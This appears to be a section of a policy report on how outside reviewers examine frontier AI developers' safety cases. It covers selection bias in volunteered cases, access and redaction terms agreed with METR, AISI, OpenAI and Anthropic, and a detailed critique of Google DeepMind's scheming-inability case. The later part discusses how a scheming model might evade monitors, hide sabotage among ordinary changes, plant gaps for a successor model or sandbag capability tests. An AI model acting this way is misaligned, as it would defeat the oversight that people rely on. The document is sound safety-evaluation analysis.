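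Access did resume. On 2 December AISI published results from its pre-deployment tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and in a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The models included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It isn't clear when AISI received that version. METR (2026) had already recorded its observations of the same model by 23 September, the day before Politico's story.

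All of this concerned access to models, and none of the reports mentions a safety case. Without access to a model, though, a reviewer can't repeat any of the tests in its safety case. Because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 publicly, journalists noticed that it hadn't gone to AISI. But if a company decides not to share a safety case, outsiders may never learn that it wrote one.

### How selection changes what a pass means

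Suppose developers write 100 safety cases in a year, and 40 of them have a decisive flaw, one serious enough that nobody should accept the case as it stands. (All numbers are invented.) Developers are happier to share good work, so they volunteer half of the 60 sound cases and only a tenth of the 40 flawed ones. Reviewers receive 30 sound cases and 4 flawed ones.

The reviewers catch 70% of the decisive flaws and wrongly flag 10% of the sound cases. Among the volunteered cases, they therefore pass on average 27 of the 30 sound ones and 1.2 of the 4 flawed ones. About 4% of the cases they pass are flawed (1.2/28.2).

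If submission then becomes mandatory, the same reviewers receive all 100 cases. They pass 54 sound cases and 12 flawed ones, so 18% of the passed cases are flawed. A forecast based on the practice results would have underestimated this share by a factor of four.

In general, if a fraction f of the cases have a decisive flaw, and reviewers catch a fraction d of the flawed cases and wrongly flag a fraction w of the sound ones, then the flawed share of what they pass is

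f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − w)]

Selection lowers f from 40% in the full set to about 12% in the volunteered set, but it doesn't change the reviewers' skill, d and w.

The volunteered set also makes it very hard to tell a good reviewer from a lazy one. The reviewers reach the right verdict on about 30 of the 34 cases, and so would someone who passed every case without reading it. On the full set, the reviewers would get 82 out of 100 right, and the person who passes everything would get 60.

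The reviewers would also seem too strict. Of the six or so volunteered cases they flag, about half are sound. Developers would have some grounds to complain, and if the reviewers responded by objecting less, they would become more lenient just before the law required developers to submit the flawed cases.

But a careful developer might do the opposite. Since no legal decision depends on the review, the developer could send the case it finds hardest, or a rough draft it wants help with. Suppose developers volunteer half of the flawed cases and a tenth of the sound ones. The table compares all three situations, with the reviewers' skill held constant.

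| | All 100 cases | Mostly sound cases volunteered | Mostly flawed cases volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cases received | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Flawed cases received | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound cases passed | 54 | 27 | 5.4 |
| Flawed cases passed | 12 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Flawed share of passed cases | 18% | 4% | 53% |

In the last column, more than half of the passed cases are flawed, and the practice results make the future look much worse than it will be. This set is still the better one to learn from, because it contains 20 decisive flaws for reviewers to look for instead of four.

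In practice, the 70% would probably change as well. Rough drafts tend to contain obvious mistakes, and if reviewers caught 90% of them, the flawed share in the last column would fall to 27%. The flaws in a developer's hardest cases may be subtle, and if reviewers caught only half, it would rise to 65%. (How reviewers could estimate their own detection rate is a separate problem.)

Nobody outside the companies can tell which pattern is more common. Published documents are probably sounder than average, since a company has little reason to publish an argument it expects to fail. Private drafts could be sounder or weaker than average. A developer that can't tell its flawed cases from its sound ones will volunteer both at the same rate, and the flawed share of passed cases will stay at 18%. OpenAI's dissent reports would make it easier to select either sound or flawed cases, because the company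 would know which ones its staff had found weak.

Reviewers can at least ask each developer how many safety cases it wrote in the past year, which models and risks they covered, and how it chose the one it submitted. A company that follows OpenAI's guidelines should be able to answer, since it would have one set of documents for each frontier training run. A developer may decline to answer or give a flattering reason for its choice. But reviewers who know they have seen, for example, one case out of twelve will be more careful about what they infer from it.

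## Agreeing access, confidentiality and publication

A developer that agrees to share a safety case still has to settle with the reviewers what they may read and publish. The developer has more bargaining power. A regulator could compel it to disclose some of the information, but reviewers without legal powers can only complain or withdraw.

The two sides should agree on at least these points before anybody opens the draft:

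- Documents: do the reviewers get only the safety case, or also the company's internal review and the test reports behind it?
- Raw evidence: the pharmacy's reviewers, for example, would want to read the model's real mistakes and the ones that staff wrote, not just the totals.
- Staff: may reviewers choose whom to interview, and may employees approach them unprompted?
- Unredacted text: which people may read it, and where do they keep it?
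- Publication: who writes the final review, and can the developer block it, delay it or cut parts of it?
- Disputes: who decides when the reviewers think a cut goes too far?

Storage matters because a reviewer that holds confidential drafts from several developers is an attractive target. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March. In May, they tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but treats both incidents as near misses.

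Developers have good reason to limit who reads a draft, but this leaves fewer colleagues to catch a reviewer's mistakes. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR at first had to confine the draft to a small team, which could discuss it with the rest of METR's core staff only later.

### Judging what the developer cuts

For that review, Anthropic gave METR the report both with and without its planned cuts and asked for public comment on them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges the cuts by four criteria:

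- Scope: what kind of material did the developer remove, and how much?
- Justification: do the reviewers agree with the reasons that the developer gave in public?
- Balance: do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: do any of the cuts bear on the reviewers' substantive disagreements with the report?

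Suppose the pharmacy chain publishes its safety case but redacts the text under the filter sub-claim as "commercially sensitive". The redacted text (also invented) reads: "The filter checks only doses written in digits. In an early trial, 3 in 100 of the model's over-the-limit answers gave the dose in words. The supplier charges £40,000 a year."

The company cut only three sentences and showed where they were. Its justification fits the price but not the other two sentences, which are embarrassing but would be of little use to a competitor. On balance, the company can withhold the price but should publish the rest. The cut is also material, because a filter that misses 3 in 100 bad answers can't block 99 in 100. With a model error rate of one in 100, the argument supports a rate no better than 3 in 10,000 (1/100 × 3/100), three times what was promised. Readers of the public version can't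 tell that this is why the reviewers rejected the claim. If the company refuses to restore the two sentences, the reviewers should at least say that their reason is in the redacted text.

METR was much happier with the real cuts. In the pilot report, Anthropic had removed small amounts of technical detail about its data filtering, its training methods, the differences between its models and the progress of its internal research. METR accepted the stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercial information, and considered the balance reasonable. It found some of the removed material important to its own assessment: an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up the computing power behind Claude Opus 4, and details of how that model differed from Opus 4.1. METR agreed that these should stay private but recommended a summary, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

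In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same criteria to five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR had minor objections to these labels, because one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk, though part of one could have stayed in. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

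The materiality criterion is too narrow as worded because it covers only disagreements. Reviewers who accepted a claim mainly because of hidden evidence would have nothing to report. METR went beyond the criterion in both reviews by describing how the hidden material affected its overall judgement. A government reviewer that borrows the criteria should ask whether a cut matters to any conclusion, favourable or not.

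The criteria also don't cover information that the developer leaves out of the report. METR says it didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included information that it gave METR only in private correspondence. Rewording is also harder to spot than redaction, because it leaves no visible mark and readers need both versions to notice it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

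Anthropic also checked METR's own text before publication. The check led to no changes in 2025. In 2026, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole 2026 review, a power METR wants removed from future agreements. Both reviews endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion, so outsiders can't rule out that it would have blocked a hostile one. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the 2026 review that it was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. An institute that has to accept a veto should insist on the same permission.

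### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms in late 2026

By autumn 2026, outside evaluators were negotiating for much more than the chance to read a draft. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies privately sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. The talks also covered having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

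Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which also reported that they work with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

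A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will study a fixed subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's internal tests of alignment.

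Transluce's pilot is the closest of these to a practice review, because its staff may read some of OpenAI's safety case documentation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises access to a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and to the raw text of their reasoning. Transluce can ask for more, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It says this level of access isn't comparable to employee-like access.

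Conversations with staff are more tightly controlled. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance may contact Apollo, but Apollo must then involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,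 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

For a reviewer of safety cases, the restriction on employees seems worse than the lack of Slack access. An employee who knows that a test went badly is most useful to reviewers who haven't thought to ask about it, but is unlikely to come forward if the company has to join the conversation.

Both companies kept the right to redact. OpenAI has agreed not to cut Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable, but it may cut the evidence behind them. Transluce faces the further restriction that it can't publish any results about internal-only models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read them. But other reviewers will learn nothing directly from Transluce's work on these models, which are the hardest to study from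 outside.

Anthropic's terms sound more generous, but a general right to redact non-public information can let a company remove most of a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. This was a bigger loss than the five passages in March, probably because of the report's subject. When a company's research methods are the evidence, its trade secrets and the reasons for concern are largely the same. One of Reuters's sources said this overlap causes arguments with the labs.

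OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. METR published its assessment of Anthropic three weeks after the company announced the new access, so any delay there was short. A practice review can be published after a longer delay than most assessments, because no decision depends on it and trainee reviewers can learn from last year's safety case.

Anthropic's main rule on conflicts of interest is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in, or depend on, the company they assess. OpenAI screens and approves each of Transluce's embedded staff, and its general protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Goodfire is a more awkward choice. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment, whose findings go mainly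 to OpenAI's researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company has insisted that it avoid their rivals. Such a rule would prevent AISI from learning to compare safety cases, because it can only do so by reading several companies' work. Using a separate team for each company would reduce some of the fear of leaks, but someone would still need permission to read more than one company's work.

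The developer has the final say in disputes. Transluce must first raise an objection with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to the company's executives and the board's safety committee. If they reject the objection, Transluce can tell the public that the restrictions affected its conclusions. METR had a similar right in its November assessment of Anthropic. This protection is weak, but it makes unreasonable restrictions embarrassing for the developer.

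Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners but concludes, rightly, it seems, that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The published terms are still useful to anyone preparing to review safety cases, because the next reviewer can ask for the best clause in each agreement.

### AISI's terms

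Some of AISI's terms appear in developers' own accounts. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates, and named the British and American institutes among the bodies it works with. OpenAI reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which lets it choose what to include.

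AISI can also publish through its own outlets. It reported the unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in 2026, so its agreements didn't stop it from publishing embarrassing findings about either company on that occasion. But those findings came from AISI's own tests, and a developer may want tighter control over what AISI writes about a confidential document that the developer's staff wrote.

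### What secrecy costs

Suppose AISI reviews the pharmacy's safety case in confidence and objects that the hand-written answers don't resemble the model's own mistakes. The company improves its test. A year later, an insurer submits a case with the same fault to a different reviewer, who passes it because AISI's finding was never shared beyond the first company.

Unlike judges, reviewers bound by separate confidentiality agreements can't look up how their peers dealt with a similar argument. Each has to work out alone how many real mistakes a test of a filter needs, so one may settle on 30 and another on 300 without ever learning that they disagree.

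Outsiders can't challenge a secret finding either. If the reviewers call the filter evidence "adequate" and the finding stays secret, no outside statistician can point out that 12 blocked mistakes are too few. Outside reviewers could examine Google DeepMind's scheming case only because the company had published it.

Readers also need detail to tell a thorough review from a weak one. METR's reviews of Anthropic list each objection with the passage it concerns and a severity grade, so anyone can see how closely the reviewers read. A one-line endorsement would not show this, since someone who had only skimmed the report could write one.

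If the public can't check the work, it has to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's ties to the company matter much more. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Ties like these would worry me less in a review whose evidence was public, since a biased reviewer's mistakes would be easier to find.

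Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor therefore has no standard to check a company's claims against. Somebody has to develop the standards first, which is very hard if outsiders must rely on judgements they can't inspect. This objection is especially strong for practice reviews, since one reason to hold them early is to learn what a good safety case looks like.

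Developers can reasonably reply that they write more frankly for a few reviewers than for the public. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at the task than reported. A company that expected every message to be published might not have disclosed this. METR has itself acknowledged that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Some details, such as attacks that still work, are also too dangerous to publish.

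These are good reasons to hide particular passages, at least for a while, but much weaker reasons to hide the reviewers' objections. METR published what Anthropic had told it about the faulty experiment, and Anthropic has continued to give METR access.

### Sharing more without publishing everything

One partial remedy is to show the full case to a few more people. The METR proposal that PulseAugur summarises includes disclosure to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. For a practice review, a second team could read the same unredacted case under the same agreement and write its objections before seeing the first team's. The two teams could then compare their work, although the public would still have to take the result on trust.

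For its report on four companies' internal models, METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public version. This allowed one group of reviewers to compare several companies, but information stayed secret unless a company approved its release. Reviewers should prefer to give the company a right to redact, because the company then has to identify what it wants removed.

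Reviewers can also say that hidden evidence exists and which claim it supports. In its November assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The pharmacy's reviewers might write: "We saw the filter's results on 400 real mistakes, which we can't publish. They support a figure of 97 in 100." Other reviewers would then know what sort of evidence to ask for. But METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't try a different one with only a table.

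AISI can often publish a finding even when it has to keep the evidence confidential. For example, reporting that a developer tested its filter only on mistakes written by staff gives away no trade secret and would help anyone reviewing a filter. AISI could collect such objections from several reviews and publish them without company names, much as it said in 2024 that it would extract publishable lessons from sensitive collaborations. There are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which company was involved, so AISI may have to wait until it has several cases with the same fault. It should get permission to publish in the first agreement, because a developer will be less inclined to give it after reading a long list of objections.

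## How to test the argument, shown on Google DeepMind's published case

Six independent reviewers analysed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro step by step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). They had only a published paper and little contact with the company, so they had to guess at much that a cooperative developer could have told them. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to counter the tendency of safety case authors to look for evidence that they are right.

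They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, developed with John Rushby. Each step of the argument needs a "side-warrant", a reason why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. Reviewers then search for defeaters, and the goal is a case with no remaining credible doubts that could change the conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's argument

The case is about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind was worried that such a model might sabotage code, sabotage research or mislead people who are making decisions. Simplified, the argument runs like this:

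- Top-level claim: the model, as the company uses it internally, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
- What severe harm requires: a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to hide its actions from the people and programs overseeing it. Situational awareness means knowing relevant facts about itself and its surroundings, using them to get what it wants, and looking for more.
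- Why it requires stealth: humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm, the company will oversee AI at least as well as it oversees humans, and AIs resemble humans in the ways that matter.
- Why it requires situational awareness: experts agree that it does.
- What the model lacks: it doesn't have both abilities. Evidence: five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If severe harm takes both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. The company therefore doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned, which would be much harder. The reviewers liked this, and they also praised Google DeepMind for laying out the argument clearly, listing some of its defeaters and releasing the tests.

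### What the claim covers

The reviewers began with the purpose of the case, because a case written to support a deployment needs better evidence than one written to try out a method. Each reviewer separately listed reasons the company might have published it. The combined list had 14 entries, from justifying the deployment to heading off regulation.

The scope of the top-level claim was also unclear. The paper is about severe harm through scheming, but the claim doesn't mention scheming. Read literally, it also covers harm that a model does by mistake or with a criminal's help, which makes it much easier to attack. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the cause.

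The paper doesn't define severe harm either. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that the company still had to say what scale of harm its argument covered. Drawing on New York's RAISE Act and British government risk categories, they set the threshold at a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They were right to insist on a threshold, since nobody can look for counterexamples to a claim about an undefined harm. But Google DeepMind may have had something worse in mind than the reviewers' threshold.

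They then tried to work out what the system was. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The word "model" could mean the language model alone or the model with its tools and memory. The reviewers drew their own diagram with eleven components, including the people who assign and check the work, the software that turns the model into an agent, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the logs. By their account, Google DeepMind had tested only one of the eleven, the language model. (This slightly overstates the gap, because the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer.)

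The other components matter because they can supply an ability that the model lacks. For example, a model that couldn't work out how its overseers monitor it could learn this from the monitoring manual if somebody put the manual in its instructions.

Google DeepMind meant the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but it did not specify any measurable sign that would end the case early. Its engineers were presumably trying to make the next model better at planning and at understanding its situation, since customers want both. The reviewers also noted the absence of documents that would normally accompany a safety case in other industries, such as a log of hazards and a target for how far to reduce each risk. Feakins and colleagues support this criticism, saying that safety engineers always describe the system and identify its hazards before they write the argument.

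### How harm could happen

The reviewers wrote their own accounts of how an internal model could do severe damage and checked whether each one needed stealth and situational awareness. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and a large part of Google's cloud business goes down. The reviewers thought this was moderately plausible without extra safeguards. Stealth and situational awareness would help, but the accident could happen without either.

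That scenario counts against the top-level claim as written, but not against an argument about scheming. A slower scenario counts against both. In it, a misaligned model that helps maintain the company's safety tools makes a scanner skip certain files. Nothing happens for months, until a more capable successor uses the gap, long after the first model's four-month safety case has expired. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this scenario as low to moderate, but rising.

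They also say that the model in this scenario generally wouldn't need stealth, because people can't check the volume of code that AI produces. But hiding one bad change among thousands of good ones sounds like a form of stealth, even if an easy one. The two sides may disagree more about what counts as stealth than about what the model would have to do, and Google DeepMind never defined "top human-level stealth" precisely enough to settle this.

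The reviewers used these scenarios to judge criticality, meaning how rigorous the case has to be. They borrowed three criteria from car safety: how bad the harm is, how exposed people are to it, and how easily somebody could stop it. The harm is severe by definition, exposure is high if all of Google uses the model, and nobody could count on stopping a model that hides what it is doing. They concluded that the case needed the rigour engineers apply to the most dangerous systems.

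The reviewers say engineers of such systems typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion. The pharmacy needed about 300 real mistakes, all blocked, to support a figure of 99 in 100. By the same arithmetic, supporting a figure of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure, and Google DeepMind had 16 tests. No developer could meet this standard by testing a model's behaviour, so the reviewers argue that developers also need other kinds of evidence.

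Feakins and colleagues are less demanding about numbers, accepting qualitative arguments and doubting that many quantitative methods from older industries will work on frontier AI. A one-in-a-billion target is probably the wrong test for an early practice case, but the reviewers' milder criticism, that Google DeepMind set no target at all, is harder to answer.

### Logic and defeaters

Two reviewers checked the logic. Each went through every step of one half of the argument, then criticised the other's work. They ended up with 20 defeaters and marked ten of them as doubts that Google DeepMind had already raised in its own paper. Most of those ten are about AI being harder to oversee than people or about the tests being a poor guide to real scheming. The other ten are mostly about the wording of the claim, the abilities that tools and memory can supply, and the lack of evidence that oversight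 works.

They objected to the "at least one of the two" form of the argument and recommended that the company show that the model lacks both abilities. The form is valid, because if severe harm needs both abilities, a model that lacks one cannot cause it. They actually disagree with the premise that harm needs both. Showing that the model lacks both would protect the case if that premise turned out to be wrong.

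This form of argument can also look stronger than it is. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness (the numbers are invented). If the two doubts are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is only 1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model deliberately failed both sets of tests, the reviewer can't be more than 95% sure that it lacks at least one of them, however good the rest of the evidence is.

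The reviewers also complained that the company attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them. Feakins and colleagues make the same complaint about AISI's hacking template. The pharmacy's mistake with its hand-written answers was also in the step from result to claim, so the complaint is about more than notation.

The evidence for the two requirements was also thin. As evidence of expert consensus on situational awareness, Google DeepMind cited a 2022 essay by Cotra and a 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers read both. Cotra supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't say how much. Ngo and colleagues also describe ways alignment can fail without any situational awareness, which Google DeepMind didn't mention.

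### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Google DeepMind's case relies heavily on the claim that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm, because the company infers from it how stealthy an AI would have to be to cause such harm. The case's diagram lists the evidence for this claim as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

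They answered with two software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by the estimate the reviewers use, cost at least $2 billion in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the company's ordinary controls, even though nobody was hiding anything.

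Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it fails their test, but CrowdStrike passes. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, so Google DeepMind's claim about humans is false as worded.

If a dangerous change can get through when nobody is trying to hide it, somebody could submit a similar change on purpose. The company could reply that these incidents were accidents, whereas its argument is about deliberate harm by a model. Accidents on this scale are rare among the enormous number of software updates, and a saboteur can't rely on that much luck. How much stealth a saboteur would need depends on how many attempts it gets.

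Suppose, again using an invented figure, that ordinary checks catch 999 in 1,000 dangerous changes. An employee who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of getting one through. A model that writes code for a whole company might make 2,000 attempts, which gives it about an 86% chance. It can make that many only if staff treat its failed attempts as ordinary bugs. If the first one makes them suspicious, the model may get no more chances than the employee. So it would need enough stealth to make sabotage look like incompetence, which seems much easier than matching the most skilled human deceivers. Google DeepMind had noted that AI agents may get more opportunities than people and so need less stealth.

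The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader hid unauthorised bets. The trader acted deliberately and had to conceal the bets, and the loss was well above the threshold. Google DeepMind could still argue about whether the trader was unusually good at concealment, but it couldn't dismiss the case as irrelevant.

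The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that Google DeepMind published, and the company can't dismiss accidents as irrelevant if it chose the broad wording deliberately. If the claim covered only scheming, the examples would show that the company probably overestimated how much stealth a scheming model needs, but not that such a model needs none. The company could repair the argument by limiting the claim to scheming and describing the controls that would stop a bad update, but the case would then hold only where those controls exist.

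### What the tests show

To weigh the test results, the reviewers used confirmation theory. For a claim C and evidence E, the question is how much more likely E would be if C were true than if it were false:

odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false)

In an example with invented figures, a model without stealth ability would fail a set of stealth tests 90% of the time, and a model that could do well on such tests might still fail 15% of the time through bad luck. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by six, so somebody who started at 50% ends up 86% sure that it can't do tasks like these. But a model that could be stealthy in real use, with memory and tools, might fail the same tests 60% of the time. In that case a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same person ends up 60% sure that the model can't be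 stealthy in real use.

The reviewers used categories from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" instead of publishing figures, because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too similar to one another. For both abilities, they judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably do what these tests measure, but only weak support to the claim that matters for deployment, which is that the model lacks the ability in real use.

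Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support for Google DeepMind's claim. In one, the model has to take a forbidden opportunity and then cover its tracks. In the other, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. A very stealthy model should have done better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The third test was a long strategic task that a model could fail simply by planning badly. The remaining two didn't support the claim and may count slightly against it. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, though this may reflect persuasion more than stealth.

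The eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three separate tests, because nine of them required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model could fail all nine because it gives up easily. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up in memory over weeks of work.

This objection seems right even by the standards of a research paper, where nine versions of one test would still be weak evidence of a general inability. But the reviewers have shown only that the results could mislead, not that they do. If real sabotage is harder than the tests, a model that fails the tests is unlikely to manage the sabotage, and the evidence is better than "weak" suggests. Google DeepMind worried about the opposite, that the tests were too hard or too specific. Someone could check this by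 giving the model memory and better tools and running the tests again. Google DeepMind had released the tests, but the reviewers' steps didn't include running them.

### Residual doubt and counter-cases

Google DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company had accepted the remaining risk. The company hadn't estimated that risk or explained why it was acceptable. Feakins and colleagues write that in established practice some risk always remains, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British regulators ask for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a company to stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer can meet that standard without answering every defeater, but it has to record which ones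 it leaves unanswered and why.

The reviewers didn't estimate their own confidence in the top-level claim. They thought it pointless while the argument still had such large holes.

Instead they wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is an argument, built from defeaters, that the safety case doesn't justify its claim.

One counter-case attacks the tests with six arguments, any one of which would be enough to undermine them. The most interesting is that a model which understood its situation could sandbag, deliberately failing a test of that understanding to get the same score as an unaware model. Google DeepMind took no measures against this, although training the model on worked solutions, as AISI's hacking template suggests, would have been a partial check.

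Another objection is that the case relies on human oversight, but Google DeepMind doesn't say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. If AI also writes the monitors and the logging software, the oversight partly depends on the system it is supposed to check. This is probably the best of the three objections, because the whole argument about stealth depends on oversight working.

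The last is that no developer can justify deploying such a system with product tests alone. The company may update the model after testing it, a flaw in the testing software may distort the results, managers may weaken oversight to save money, and staff may lack the training or confidence to raise problems. Feakins and colleagues make much the same point about aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they didn't crash in tests. The point is sound, but it would defeat almost any safety case that a frontier developer has published, so it is little help in judging this one.

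Some AI researchers want reviewers to consider a related idea, the "risk case", alongside the safety case, but Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence examined and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a weak objection to counter-cases, which only organise criticism of a safety case and are no use without one.

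### Whether it was only research

Many of the reviewers' complaints are fair only if Google DeepMind relied on the case to deploy the model. A research paper doesn't need a hazard log or an account of the company's safety culture. The reviewers acknowledge that they applied the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether the company had used the case to make one.

The evidence is mixed. The company cited the case in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public document about the model's release. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the company's capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". Two months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the argument about stealth and situational awareness for the company's next major model, and said that the company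 still didn't tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. The report also narrowed the argument to sabotage of code, research and decisions. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges.

So the case was probably closer to research than to a formal gate. That answers the counter-case about process and excuses most of the missing documents. The claim about humans under oversight and the nine near-identical tests are still weaknesses, since a research paper also has to support its conclusions.

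The excuse is also becoming weaker. In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, the company published version 3.1 of the framework (Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)), which made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google will treat its risk as acceptable. A finding that a model lacks these abilities now helps to clear it for release, so the reviewers' doubts about the tests matter more for future models than they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

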